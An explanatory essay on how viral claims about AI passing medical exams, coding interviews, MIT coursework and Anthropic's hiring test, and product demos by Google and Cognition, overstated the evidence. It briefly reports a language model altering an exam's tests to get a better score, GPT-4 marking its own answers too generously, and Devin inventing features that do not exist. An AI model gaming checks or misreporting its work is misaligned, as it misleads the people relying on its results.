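Many of the exam makers' findings were weaknesses of one early model. ChatGPT answered 76 of the 377 questions (20%) correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. It answered 32% of the questions on biostatistics, epidemiology, research ethics and regulation correctly, compared with 67% of the rest. When a question referred to a graph it could not see, it described an imaginary one.

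ChatGPT's explanations could also mislead students who wanted to learn from them. Kung and colleagues found that the explanations agreed with its answers 94.6% of the time, which they took as a sign of sound clinical reasoning. But when they made ChatGPT justify its choices, its explanations agreed with 85.1% of its wrong answers, so a student could read a coherent argument for a mistake. Yaneva and colleagues similarly wrote that ChatGPT "appears equally confident whether or not its answer is correct."

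The low scores soon went out of date, as findings about what a particular model can't do usually do. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) treats expert-level results on exam-style medical questions as established. Its starting model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 94.2% on one benchmark of written cases with multiple-choice answers. A claim that AI can pass this kind of exam would now be easy to defend.

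Other objections were about the exam. Yaneva and colleagues point out that doctors must also complete medical school and then a residency, which is years of supervised hospital work, and that they have to demonstrate skills there that the exam does not test. Raising the score from 60% to 95% doesn't answer this objection, because the exam still leaves out those skills.

### What the exam leaves out

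An exam question gives the candidate the relevant facts, after someone else has talked to the patient and picked out what matters. *ResidencyRL* includes a simulated case in which the doctor has to ask for a key fact. A 33-year-old woman comes in with swollen lips and suspects an allergy. She takes "a blood pressure pill" and will name it only if the doctor asks which one. It is lisinopril, which she started two weeks ago and which is causing the swelling. An exam question would probably mention lisinopril in the first two sentences, and the candidate would only have to recognise the side effect.

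Researchers can measure this difference by giving a model the same cases in several formats. CRAFT-MD, a benchmark of 1,273 cases, does this. In one condition the model reads a written summary of the case, and in the other it has to interview a simulated patient. It then either picks from a list of diagnoses or writes its own. Liévin and colleagues report these scores for Gemini 3.5 Flash before any extra training:

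| | Picks from a list | Writes its own diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a written summary | 94.2% | 81.3% |
| Interviews the patient | 82.4% | 58.1% |

The model scores about 13 points lower without the list and about 12 points lower when it has to interview the patient. With both changes it scores 36 points lower, considerably more than the two losses combined. The top left cell is close to what a licensing exam tests, and the bottom right is closer to what a doctor does.

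AgentClinic, another benchmark with simulated patients, showed a similar pattern. The same model correctly diagnosed 81.4% of cases adapted from exam-style questions, but only 53.5% of cases based on real hospital records.

None of these scores has a human comparison, and doctors would presumably lose points too without the answer options. Liévin and colleagues note that settling on a diagnosis too early is the most common source of diagnostic error among doctors and a common fault in AI systems. So the scores are good evidence that exam results overstate how well a model would do in a consultation, but they don't show whether it would do worse than a doctor.

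*MentalHospital* (2026) tested 12 language models, 14 medical trainees and 8 experts in a simulated psychiatric clinic. On the five objective measures, the trainees beat Baichuan-M2, the strongest of the specialised medical models, by an average of 27 percentage points, and the experts beat it by 37. Baichuan-M2 dates from 2025, so part of this gap may close with stronger models. The quality ratings were more mixed. The experts were better at interviewing, scoring 4.25 against 3.72 for the best model, but the best models did better on diagnostic rigour and choice of treatment. They also expressed more empathy, scoring 2.16 against the experts' low 1.22.

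### AI systems against doctors in 2026

By 2026, researchers were testing AI systems on whole consultations and comparing them with doctors. *Nature* published two of these studies on 17 June, and Feng (冯, 2026) summarises both in *堪比内科医生，科学家开发医疗AI模型管理患者*, a Chinese news report.

The first study is from Heidelberg University Hospital, where Jakob Kather and colleagues built a system called MIRA and evaluated it on more than 500 real emergency department cases. MIRA interviewed a second AI, which played the patient using the history in the medical record, and could choose among more than 85,000 tests, treatments and other actions. It made the right diagnosis 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for a panel of six doctors. This largely answers the complaint that exams supply all the facts, because MIRA had to ask for them, but the simulated patient could only repeat what a doctor or nurse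 had chosen to record.

The other study tested AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations, against 21 primary care doctors in 100 cases, each spanning several visits. Actors played the patients, according to Google, and specialist physicians compared the results without knowing which were AMIE's. AMIE matched the doctors in overall reasoning about managing the patients' conditions, and its plans were more precise and followed clinical guidelines more closely. The guideline result is less surprising than the rest, since AMIE looks up guidelines as it works and the researchers designed the cases to reflect them.

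The Decoder reports on another Google system from 2026, an "AI co-clinician" that talks to patients in simulated telemedicine visits. But primary care doctors beat this one in all seven areas the researchers evaluated. The gap was widest in physical examinations and in catching warning signs of serious illness. These skills are presumably among the hardest to test with written questions.

Headlines still tend to leave out the conditions of a test. In October 2026 International Business Times UK published *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026), whose full headline ends with "Than Real Doctors". The page's description mentions that the doctors were generalists and that the test was a controlled simulation. The simulation uses 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the system has to request each piece of information before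 seeing it. A journal has little reason to print routine cases, so beating generalists on these is weak evidence of how the system would perform on an ordinary day in a clinic.

### ResidencyRL and the "cooked" doctors

The viral medical claim of August 2026 was much further from its source than the one about ChatGPT. On 7 August, Liévin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind and Google Research, posted *ResidencyRL*, a method for training a model to conduct consultations by practising on simulated patients. Within days, a post on X declared doctors "officially cooked" and called the system "AlphaGo for medicine", after the program that beat a world champion at Go. The post drew more than 31,000 views in 48 hours, Black Dot Research reports in *Does a new AI study mean doctors are being made obsolete?* (2026).

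The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things, receives scores, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. It works like this:

1. A language model writes about 57,000 patient cases, each with a correct diagnosis. In some, the patient hides an important fact or plays down an emergency.
2. Gemini 3.5 Flash plays the doctor, and a second copy of it plays the patient. The "doctor" asks questions for up to 60 turns, then submits a diagnosis, a treatment plan and notes.
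3. Another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, grades the consultation. The treatment plan counts for a third of the main score and the diagnosis for two ninths, with the rest split among communication, thoroughness, documentation and style. The grader then subtracts penalties for dangerous mistakes, such as missing a red flag.
4. The "doctor" attempts each case several times, and training shifts it towards the attempts that scored best.

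The post on X gave three figures, and all of them are in the paper. What they measure is a different matter.

| Figure in the post | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 88% diagnostic accuracy | Share of 200 simulated difficult cases in which the AI grader gave the diagnosis at least 4 out of 5. The score before training was 81%. |
| 31% fewer missed red flags | The model missed red flags in 31.5% of the difficult cases, down from 45.5% before training. |
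| Clinicians preferred it 87.6% of the time | Doctors compared 97 pairs of simulated consultations. The other consultation in each pair was by the same model before training. |

The last row matters most. No human doctor took part in the consultations, though a reader of the post would assume that clinicians had preferred the AI to one. The paper only compares the trained model with its untrained version, so it offers no evidence about whether either is better than a doctor.

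The other two figures are also weaker than they look, because the same kind of automated grading produced both the training signal and these test scores. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that the grader is biased towards the trained model, so they rely mainly on tests from outside the training set-up. In those tests, the trained model improved clearly on simulated follow-up visits and on cancer cases, which it had not trained on. Its gains of a few points on AgentClinic and CRAFT-MD were not statistically significant. In the hardest CRAFT-MD condition, where it interviews the patient and writes its own diagnosis, its score rose from 58.1% to 62.8%.

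It also still missed red flags in nearly a third of the difficult cases, the same weakness The Decoder reports for Google's co-clinician. Those cases were deliberately hard, and it isn't known how many red flags doctors would have missed in them.

Black Dot Research, a fact-checker in Singapore, rated the claim false on 13 August, six days after the paper came out. It argues mainly that Google tested the system only in simulation and that the researchers want trials in real clinics. It also cites a 2025 review in *Frontiers in Medicine*, which found that the accuracy of AI diagnostic tools often drops by 15 to 30% in real use. These are good reasons, but Black Dot repeats the 87.6% figure without explaining what the clinicians were comparing, and that explanation would be the most direct reply to the post.

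The distortion also started in a different place from the one in 2023. Kung and colleagues had at least written that ChatGPT was near the pass mark, and their first version may have claimed more. Liévin and colleagues wrote in their abstract that testing in real-world practice "remains necessary", but the person who posted on X left that out.

### The first real patients

Only a study in a working clinic can answer the objection that simulations and exams leave out part of a doctor's job. Google has begun this work with its chatbot AMIE, which took medical histories from patients at a primary care clinic in a study *The Lancet* published in October 2026. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds they had set in advance. They corrected or added to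 as many as six conversations.

That is encouraging, but with no stops in only 98 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would be a lot for a system that talks to thousands of patients. The study took place at a single hospital, and Google's parent company paid for it. It had no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether AMIE took better or worse histories than a nurse or a questionnaire would have. Google announced the study as *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). Without a comparison group, the study can suggest such an improvement but not show it.

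Google has also launched a nationwide study of AI in real virtual care. Comparing patient outcomes in that study with outcomes under ordinary care would test the clinical ability that the exam scores were supposed to indicate.

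## Programming tests: a Google interview, MIT coursework and Anthropic's hiring exam

Programming should be easier to test than medicine because a computer can run an answer to check whether it works. Between 2023 and 2025, an internal Google note, a preprint about MIT coursework and a hiring test at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each led to a viral claim about AI and programming. Only Anthropic's claim is known to rest on a computer-measured score, and it held up best.

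### The Google interview

On 31 January 2023, CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors* described internal documents about Google's response to ChatGPT, then two months old. Google had been comparing the chatbot with LaMDA, its own conversational model. A note in one document read, "Amazingly ChatGPT gets hired at L3 when interviewed for a coding position." L3 is Google's entry level for software engineers.

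CNBC quotes nothing else about the interview, and its article doesn't give the questions, who marked the answers, how many times anyone ran the test, or whether a human interviewer took part. The note doesn't mention whether LaMDA would have done as well. None of the other comparisons CNBC describes tested programming. Google's staff asked both chatbots whether AI would replace programmers, and had them write a comic film scene in the style of Wes Anderson. They also asked a riddle about how many people are in a room with three women, two of whom have just given birth, and the children's fathers. LaMDA correctly answered seven, and ChatGPT answered five.

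The claim grew firmer as it spread. Business Insider's headline on 1 February was *ChatGPT could hypothetically get hired as an entry level coder* (2023). By 6 February, MyBroadband, a South African technology site, was reporting in *ChatGPT passes Google's coding job test* (2023) that ChatGPT had "passed a tough coding interview". It added that the team had used questions from Google's real interviews, which may be true but isn't in CNBC's report.

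Google's spokesperson told CNBC only that the company tests its AI internally, so outsiders had nothing to check. The best indirect evidence comes from Anthropic, where Tristan Hume is a lead on the performance optimisation team. He writes in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026) that the company's interview questions in 2023 used common tasks, which early Claude models solved easily because they had so much knowledge of them. ChatGPT may well have answered a standard coding question at the level of a new hire. But if familiarity was the reason, a good answer is weak evidence of how it would handle a problem that nobody had written about.

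### Old problems and new ones

Each problem on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, has a date, so it is simple to test whether a model does better on problems it could have seen in training. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. When the model came out in March 2023, the software engineer Horace He pointed out that it solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones.

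Twenty problems is a small sample, but the split is extreme. If GPT-4 had been equally likely to solve each of the 20 and had solved ten, the chance of those ten being all the older ones would be 1 in 184,756. This calculation doesn't rule out that the newer "easy" problems were harder.

In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote the newsletter AI Snake Oil, tested GPT-4 on easy contest problems from different times in 2021. It regularly solved those from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. They don't report how many problems they tried, but contest problems are unlikely to have become much harder in a week. When they gave GPT-4 only the title of a problem, it produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, with the round number off by one. GPT-4 had no internet access, so it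 must have memorised the link.

None of this refutes a figure that OpenAI published. The company had reported that GPT-4 did very poorly on recent Codeforces problems. Narayanan and Kapoor were concerned about the exams, where questions are hard to sort by date. OpenAI had checked for contamination by searching the training data for three random 50-character strings from each exam question. That search would miss a copy of the question with different names and numbers.

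Narayanan and Kapoor's larger argument applies even when a particular exam question wasn't in a model's training data. The data still contains many similar questions, and any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than either resembles a lawyer's work. So a model can do well with much shallower reasoning than a person would need. They also argued that professional exams put too much weight on subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at. They wanted researchers to study professionals doing real tasks with AI's help, and thought that even a comparison with people who have internet access would be better than an exam.

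The argument about validity has held up better than some of the evidence for it. As one sign of memorisation, the post cited an MBA exam question that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had altered in ways that wouldn't fool a person. ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, got the altered version wrong. A reader replied under the post that GPT-4 got it right every time.

### A perfect score on MIT's coursework

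On 15 June 2023, *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 could answer every question in a test set from MIT's mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science courses, excluding questions with images. GPT-3.5 could solve a third of the curriculum. The preprint had 15 authors, several of them MIT professors. Twitter users summarised the result as "GPT-4 scores 100% on MIT EECS Curriculum" and retweeted the paper more than 500 times in a day.

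The score came out of a pipeline with five steps.

1. The researchers collected 4,550 questions and solutions from problem sets and exams in 30 courses, and drew a random test set of 288 questions without images.
2. GPT-4 answered each question with no examples to go on. Then GPT-4, as the grader, compared the answer with the official solution and marked it out of 5.
3. If the answer fell short of full marks, the program asked again and put three similar questions from the dataset, with their solutions, into the prompt. This is called few-shot prompting. If that failed too, the program also asked for step-by-step reasoning.
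4. If the answer was still wrong, the program told GPT-4 to criticise it and try again, up to twice. The second time, its instructions called the previous answer "incorrect".
5. The program went through this sequence for three "experts", roles that it told GPT-4 to play. One fully correct answer was enough for a question to count as solved.

The reported score rose from 90% with no examples to 93% with examples, 95% with step-by-step reasoning, 97% with self-criticism and 100% with the experts.

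### How the answers leaked

Three final-year MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, came across the paper on the morning of Friday 16 June. Within two hours they suspected problems with the dataset, and by the next day they had published a critique. The Chinese AI news outlet 新智元 reported the details on 19 June in *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑!爆火论文数据集漏洞百出,马库斯、LeCun震惊* (2023).

At least ten of the 288 questions were impossible to answer as written. One required a comparison with "problem 2", which wasn't in the dataset. Another needed access to a live terminal, and at least one was a statement with no question in it. A legitimate score could therefore be no higher than about 97%, so a perfect score was evidence of a fault.

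One leak came from the few-shot examples. The program chose them by searching the dataset for the most similar questions, and the test set alone contained 14 duplicates, identical or a few characters apart. The students measured the overlap between each question and its examples and found that many pairs were nearly the same, some with exactly the same wording. In those cases, the prompt contained the solution to the question GPT-4 was answering. This has the same effect on the score as the usual kind of contamination, in which the answers are in the training data.

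The repeated attempts were another leak, because the program used the grader's copy of the solution, which GPT-4 never saw, to decide whether to ask again. 新智元 describes the number of tries as unlimited, but the code it reproduces allows at most 15, with up to five graded answers for each of three experts. Multiple-choice questions made up 16% of the test, and someone guessing at random among four options would pick the right one at least once in 15 tries about 99% of the time.

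Repeated attempts also give the grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. If GPT-4 accepts a wrong answer one time in 20, and those mistakes are independent, a question it can never answer correctly has a 54% chance of getting full marks at least once in 15 tries. This could explain why the impossible questions were counted as solved.

The code also had a bug. The function that asked GPT-4 a question without examples expected a role for GPT-4 to play and then the question, but the program supplied them in the wrong order. GPT-4 therefore received the question as its role and the name of an expert as the question.

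### What GPT-4 scored when people marked it

The students reran the test without examples. Their first result was about 62.5%, according to Analytics India Magazine. They then began marking answers by hand, with help from volunteers who had or were working towards PhDs. Of the answers to the first 96 questions, a third of the set, about 58% were correct, 32% were incorrect, and the rest were invalid or mostly correct. With a sample that small, the share of correct answers could be ten points higher or lower. Chowdhuri and colleagues also warned that they hadn't double-checked the marks.

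The leaks in the later steps drew most of the discussion of the paper, but those steps added only ten points, from 90% to 100%. The preprint reported the 90% as GPT-4's score with no examples and no second tries. The students measured roughly the same thing and got 58%. Most of the gap between 100% and 58% was therefore there before any re-prompting, and the most likely cause is that GPT-4 marked its own answers too generously. A table in the preprint's appendix should have raised the same suspicion. It gives GPT-4 a solve rate of 79% on questions with images, when the public version of GPT-4 could only read text. Unless the researchers had described the images in words, GPT-4 was getting full marks on questions it had only partly seen.

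Iddo Drori, the Boston University computer scientist who posted the preprint, was already presenting its conclusion in February 2023, before GPT-4's release. According to the slides from that talk, Drori (2023), ChatGPT solves "only" a third of the curriculum and "our approaches" solve all of it. Drori's reason for the extra tries was that models should have the same ways of learning as people, including worked examples and several attempts. Students do get worked examples and redo their homework, but nobody with the answer key sends them back until they are right and then records only the final mark.

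### The withdrawal

On 24 June, nine days after posting the preprint, Drori withdrew it. The same day, three MIT professors among its authors, Armando Solar-Lezama, Tonio Buonassisi and Yoon Kim, said in a statement quoted by Wccftech (2023) that Drori had posted the paper without the consent of many co-authors and after hearing about problems that needed correcting. According to a *Chronicle of Higher Education* report summarised in iSchools' *AI Claim Debunked* (2023), Solar-Lezama added that MIT's instructors had not given permission for the use of their course materials, although Drori had assured him that they had.

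The official notice gives the permission problem as the only reason for the withdrawal and doesn't mention the leaks or the grading. The abstract, with its "perfect solve rate", is still on the page, so a reader who finds the paper there wouldn't learn that the result was wrong.

The professors' statement ends, "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree." That is also a claim about what GPT-4 can do, and the audit doesn't establish it. According to 新智元, Chowdhuri criticized the paper's method but allowed that language models might be able to pass MIT's courses. He said only that this paper had not shown it.

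*Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024) gives a better idea of how well GPT-4 could do coursework. It uses 5,579 questions from 50 courses at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland, and the staff who wrote the open questions marked answers to them. GPT-4 got about 66% right on average. The figure rises to 85% if a question counts as solved when any one of eight ways of prompting works, but that means choosing the best attempt afterwards.

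No one seems to have rerun the MIT test on a recent model, which would presumably do far better than GPT-4. Solar-Lezama's emphasis has changed. In *Training the Next Generation of Computer Scientists with MIT Professor Armando Solar-Lezama* (Woods, 2026), he calls the models "very good already" and expects them to get much better at anything that is quick and easy to check. In January 2026, MIT set up a committee to assess how people there use AI and to propose a policy. The committee writes in its final report that it soon saw the need to ask deeper questions about the structure and value of an MIT education.

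### Anthropic's two-hour test

On 24 November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* stated that the new model had scored higher than any human candidate on the company's take-home exam for performance engineers, within the two-hour limit. Performance engineers make software run faster on a given machine.

A footnote says the result used "parallel test-time compute", in which the model makes many attempts at once and the system selects among them. It also says that Opus 4.5 matched the best human candidate when it worked without a time limit in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The announcement also notes that the exam doesn't test collaboration, communication or the instincts that people develop over years.

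Press coverage varied in how much of this it included. VentureBeat explained the multiple attempts in the same sentence as the result. AI News wrote that Opus 4.5 had won "under identical constraints", which is wrong because a candidate can't try a problem several times in parallel. TechTalks' *What to know about Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) included the claim but repeated a caution about judging language models by tests for humans, similar to one Narayanan and Kapoor gave in 2023.

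Hume, who designed the exam, published a fuller account in January 2026. Candidates receive a program that runs on a simulated AI chip and have to make it faster. The program starts out doing one thing at a time, and candidates rewrite it so the chip does many at once. The score is the number of clock cycles the chip needs to finish, so lower is better.

About 1,000 people took the original four-hour version in its first year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its performance engineering team. By May 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was good enough that more than half of the candidates would have done better by giving it the whole test. Then Claude Opus 4 beat almost all the candidates. Hume found where that model began to struggle, made that the starting point of a second version, and cut the time limit to two hours.

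The two-hour limit had existed for only a few months, which narrows the claim in the announcement. "Any human candidate ever" can't include the 1,000 or so people who took the first version, at least not on the same terms. Hume doesn't say how many people took the second.

In an ordinary Claude Code session, Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour and then stopped, concluding, as most people do, that it had hit a limit on how fast the chip could move data. After Hume told it how low a cycle count was possible, it found the trick that gets around the limit. After two hours it had equalled the best human score for that time. The person who set that score had relied heavily on Claude 4, an earlier model, because Anthropic lets candidates use AI on this test.

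Hume's benchmark figures show how much the result depends on the time and on the harness, the software that manages the model's attempts.

| Solution | Clock cycles |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours in the harness | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary session, about equal to the best human in two hours | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, two hours in the harness | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours in the harness | 1,487 |
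| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved harness | 1,363 |

In two hours, the harness version used 12% fewer cycles than the best human, which is the result in the announcement. With no time limit, the fastest human solution was still "substantially" better than anything Claude had produced, although Hume doesn't give its cycle count. This seems to conflict with the announcement's footnote, which reports that Opus 4.5 matched the best human without a time limit. Both can be true if the footnote means the best human score *within two hours*, a reading Hume's figures support, but few readers would have understood it that way.

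### What happened when outsiders tried it

Along with Hume's account, Anthropic released the original exam for anyone to attempt. In *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge*, an engineer named Tejo reached 1,514 cycles, better than Opus 4.5's two-hour score but not its 11.5-hour one. Claude Code had got stuck on its own, so Tejo worked out the key ideas and told the AI to implement them. In *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*, Dmytro had Google's Gemini 3 Pro improve the program over repeated rounds. It reached 2,160 cycles in about 30 minutes for $3, slightly better than Opus 4 after many hours, but made almost no progress in the next two hours. Neither attempt repeats Anthropic's two-hour run, but both fit the pattern in Hume's account, where models improve quickly at first and then get stuck because they lack a necessary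 idea.

Anthropic (2026) added a warning to the exam's instructions that every solution below 1,300 cycles on the first day was invalid because a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier. The investment firm Paradigm, which hosts a public leaderboard for the exam, now scores entries with code that contestants can't change and rejects any that exploit the scoring system.

### Choosing the best of many tries

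Both the MIT preprint and Anthropic's announcement reported the best of several attempts, but the two systems selected it differently. The MIT program needed the answer key, which no student has during an exam. Anthropic's system could find the fastest program by running each one and counting the cycles. Candidates can do that too, as often as they like, so the selection gave the model no information that people lacked. Making several attempts did let the model do much more work in the same two hours, which is a fair objection to the claim of "identical constraints".

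The other differences come from the scoring. As grader, GPT-4 could mistakenly mark a wrong answer as right, and 15 tries gave it many chances to do so. A simulator that counts cycles makes no such errors unless someone tampers with it, which the first day's entries showed was possible. Anthropic also had scores from real applicants on the same task, while the MIT preprint had no human scores and compared GPT-4 only with a perfect mark.

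Most of the evidence still comes from Anthropic, which was selling the model and held the human scores. But its account includes details that an advertisement would leave out, such as the hint, the record holder's use of Claude and the better human solutions.

The result's implications for engineers are less certain. Hume has some evidence that the exam predicts how well people do the job. The top scorer in an early group started improving Anthropic's core code straight away and found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came directly from undergraduate degrees, with little on paper except their exam results. But people who do well on the exam tend to have other skills too, and a model that does well may not. Anthropic's performance engineers now spend their time on difficult debugging, system design, and checking and simplifying Claude's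 code, work that Hume finds hard to test objectively in a short exam.

### Hiring when the model passes the exam

With Opus 4.5 available, a candidate's best strategy on Anthropic's test would be to let Claude do it. Some colleagues suggested banning AI, but Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce and wanted people to be able to distinguish themselves with the tools they would have on the job. Others suggested requiring candidates to do much better than Claude could on its own. But people spend about half of the two hours understanding the problem, and Hume feared they would always lag behind the model and end up watching it work.

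Hume based the first replacement test on a hard optimisation from Anthropic's own code, which involved rearranging data in a chip's memory. Opus 4.5 found a shortcut Hume hadn't thought of. After Hume blocked it, the model still solved the problem when given a longer thinking budget. Engineers have struggled with this kind of problem on many machines, so Claude probably had plenty of relevant training data.

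Anthropic's current exam is a set of small puzzles modelled on Zachtronics games, in which players program with a tiny, awkward set of instructions. Candidates must use as few instructions as possible, and they get no debugging tools, so deciding whether to build some is part of the test. Opus 4.5 failed the puzzle Hume tried on it, and colleagues confirmed that people could outperform the model. Early scores match the quality of candidates' past work. The drawback is that the exam no longer looks much like the job, and Hume writes that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have."

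Candidates can still use AI on the new exam, although Anthropic's general rule is that applicants should do take-home tests without AI unless told otherwise. For its live interviews, Hume wrote a harder question in 2023 because Claude could already solve the others. Claude 3 Opus solved the first part and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the second, but the company still uses the question because AI can solve its other live questions too. Anthropic is only one employer, and an unusual one, since it can test each exam on a model before applicants have access to that model.

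## Product demonstrations that showed more than the product could do

A product demonstration usually shows a few tasks that went well. Viewers can't see the attempts the company left out, the exact prompts, the waiting time an editor removed, or the help someone gave when the system got stuck. Even if the model produced every word on the screen, the demonstration can give viewers a false idea of the product. An exam score is easier to check because it comes with a list of questions, and an outsider can ask which ones the model got wrong.

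### Google's Gemini video

Google introduced Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, on 6 December 2023 and released a video called "Hands-on with Gemini" as part of the launch. In the video, a pair of hands draws a duck, shuffles cups and makes gestures on a table while a person talks, and Gemini replies aloud almost at once. TechCrunch reported that the video got a million views in about a day.

The conversation in the video never took place in that form. Google had used still frames from the footage and typed its questions, so Gemini did not receive speech or moving video. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg reported how the video was made, and Google then confirmed it to the BBC (*Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*).

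Google had published many of its real prompts on launch day in a blog post, *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023). These prompts differ a good deal from what the video shows.

| Scene | In the video | What Google gave Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | Someone silently makes the gestures, and Gemini names the game | All three gestures together, with the hint that it's a game |
| Planets | Someone asks whether three sketches are in the right order | A typed question that also said to consider the distance from the sun |
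| Cups and ball | Gemini follows the ball as the cups move | Still images, a format for recording the ball's position, and two worked examples |
| Rubber duck | Gemini works out the material after someone squeezes the duck | A photo, and a typed note that the duck squeaks |
| World map | Gemini invents a guessing game | The rules of the game and a sample round about Greenland |

Gemini's answers depended partly on the hints. When Google showed it the fist alone, it described a person knocking on a wooden door. Chen also admits that Gemini sometimes lost track of the ball when the swap involved two empty cups. The video has no such failures because Google's researchers edited together successful responses, according to *Google Faces Backlash for Fabricating AI Interactivity* in the trade magazine Assembly.

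Google disclosed some of the editing. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry*, describes a line at the start of the video that read "Sequences shortened throughout". The video's description, below the "more" button, added that Google had reduced the delays and shortened Gemini's answers, and it linked to the blog post. Neither note mentioned still images or typed prompts, so someone who read both would still have thought the video showed a real conversation, with the delays and answers shortened.

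Five days after the launch, Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of Google's chatbot Bard, defended the video as "completely real" and said that all the prompts and responses were real too (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). That may be true of the text, but the complaint was about how the prompts reached the model. Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind gave a better defence, that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like". Vinyals also posted a version of the planets test without the hint about the sun, though its prompt told Gemini that it was an expert on planets.

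People who wanted to try Gemini after watching the video would probably have been disappointed anyway. Google hadn't said which version the video used, and the version available in Bard at the time was Gemini Pro, which Robison puts at roughly the level of GPT-3.5.

In September 2024 the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for US advertising, announced that Google had agreed to unlist the video, which removes it from search results, and to show it only with the blog post (BBB National Programs, *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video*, 2024). The division had inquired into the video but did not rule on whether it was misleading.

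Assistants that can talk with people about a live camera picture are now common consumer products, and Google offers its own. The video showed where the technology was going, but it was still misleading about what Gemini could do in December 2023.

### Devin and the freelance job

On 12 March 2024 a startup called Cognition announced Devin, an agent that plans a programming task, then writes, runs and fixes the code with its own editor and browser. The chief executive's announcement, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024), said that Cognition had tried giving Devin real jobs on Upwork, a website for freelancers, and that "it could do those too". Cognition's launch post, quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs*, went further, saying that Devin had "completed real jobs on Upwork" and passed practical interviews at leading AI companies.

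The announcement also reported that Devin fixed 13.86% of a random quarter of the problems in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported in open-source software projects. The best earlier system had fixed 1.96%, so this was a big advance, but Devin still failed about six times in seven. A product that fails this often can still make a good video. If it succeeds one time in seven and the attempts are independent, a company that films 20 attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one success. Wu doesn't say how many Upwork jobs Cognition tried.

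In April Carl Brown, a software engineer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, went through the Upwork video in detail. 80 Level's *“First AI Software Engineer” Creators Are Accused of Lying* prints the job posting. The customer wanted detailed instructions for running some existing AI models on a rented Amazon server. Cognition gave Devin only the posting's sentence about running the models and told it to figure out the rest. Devin ran them and wrote a report instead of the instructions. The person who posted the job later made a video pointing out what Devin had got wrong.

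Brown also found that Devin had fixed bugs in a file it had written itself, which wasn't in the customer's project. The project's own instructions still worked after a one-line change, and Brown did the real job in about half an hour. According to The Information's *When Does ‘Fake It Till You Make It’ Just Become ‘Faking It’?*, Devin seems to have taken more than six hours, and the video gave little sense of this.

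In Tangermann's *The “First AI Software Engineer” Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks*, Brown calls what Devin did "kind of impressive" and uses the word "lie" only for Cognition's promise that viewers would watch Devin get paid for doing work. This seems to me a fair way to divide blame between the product and its publicity, but the video doesn't establish what Devin could do. Cognition left out the request for instructions, so nobody learned whether Devin could have written them.

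Neither 80 Level nor Tangermann quotes a reply from Cognition. Wu discussed the launch and its critics in a podcast interview two years later, according to the chapter list in Metacast's *Scott Wu, Cognition*.

Hardly anyone else could check, because most people had to join a waiting list. In *Anatomy of a Viral Product Video* (2025), the blogger sallysliu counts 15 endorsements that Cognition reposted on launch day and finds signs that only five of their writers had tried Devin. It went on general sale on 10 December 2024, nine months after the launch, for $500 a month.

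The research lab Answer.AI then spent a month giving Devin real work and described the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). Of 20 tasks, 14 failed, three succeeded and three were inconclusive. The list of tasks at the end of the article gives this breakdown:

| Kind of task | Succeeded | Failed | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a new project | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
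| Analysing existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing an existing project | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The team couldn't find a pattern that predicted which tasks would work. In the table, none of the nine tasks on existing code succeeded, which is weak evidence that those tasks were harder. If the three successes had fallen at random among the 20 tasks, they would all have missed those nine about one time in seven. Most software engineers work on existing code.

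One team member asked Devin to put several applications into a single deployment on a hosting service that doesn't allow it, and Devin spent more than a day trying and invented features the service doesn't have. Another spent hours on a feature with Devin, gave up, and wrote it alone in about 90 minutes. The test was probably harder than average, because several tasks used Answer.AI's own programming tools, which Devin struggled with even with the documentation.

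Another early customer had similar results. *Testing Devin* (2024) reports one full success and one partial success in ten tasks, at a cost of $212. Four months later, the same customer thought the subscription was a good investment. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) compares Devin to having three to five interns per engineer, but says it still failed when a task became slightly more complex. A product that fails most of the time can therefore be worth buying if someone checks its work and the failures cost little. The 13.86% in the launch announcement was closer to these customers' results than the video was.

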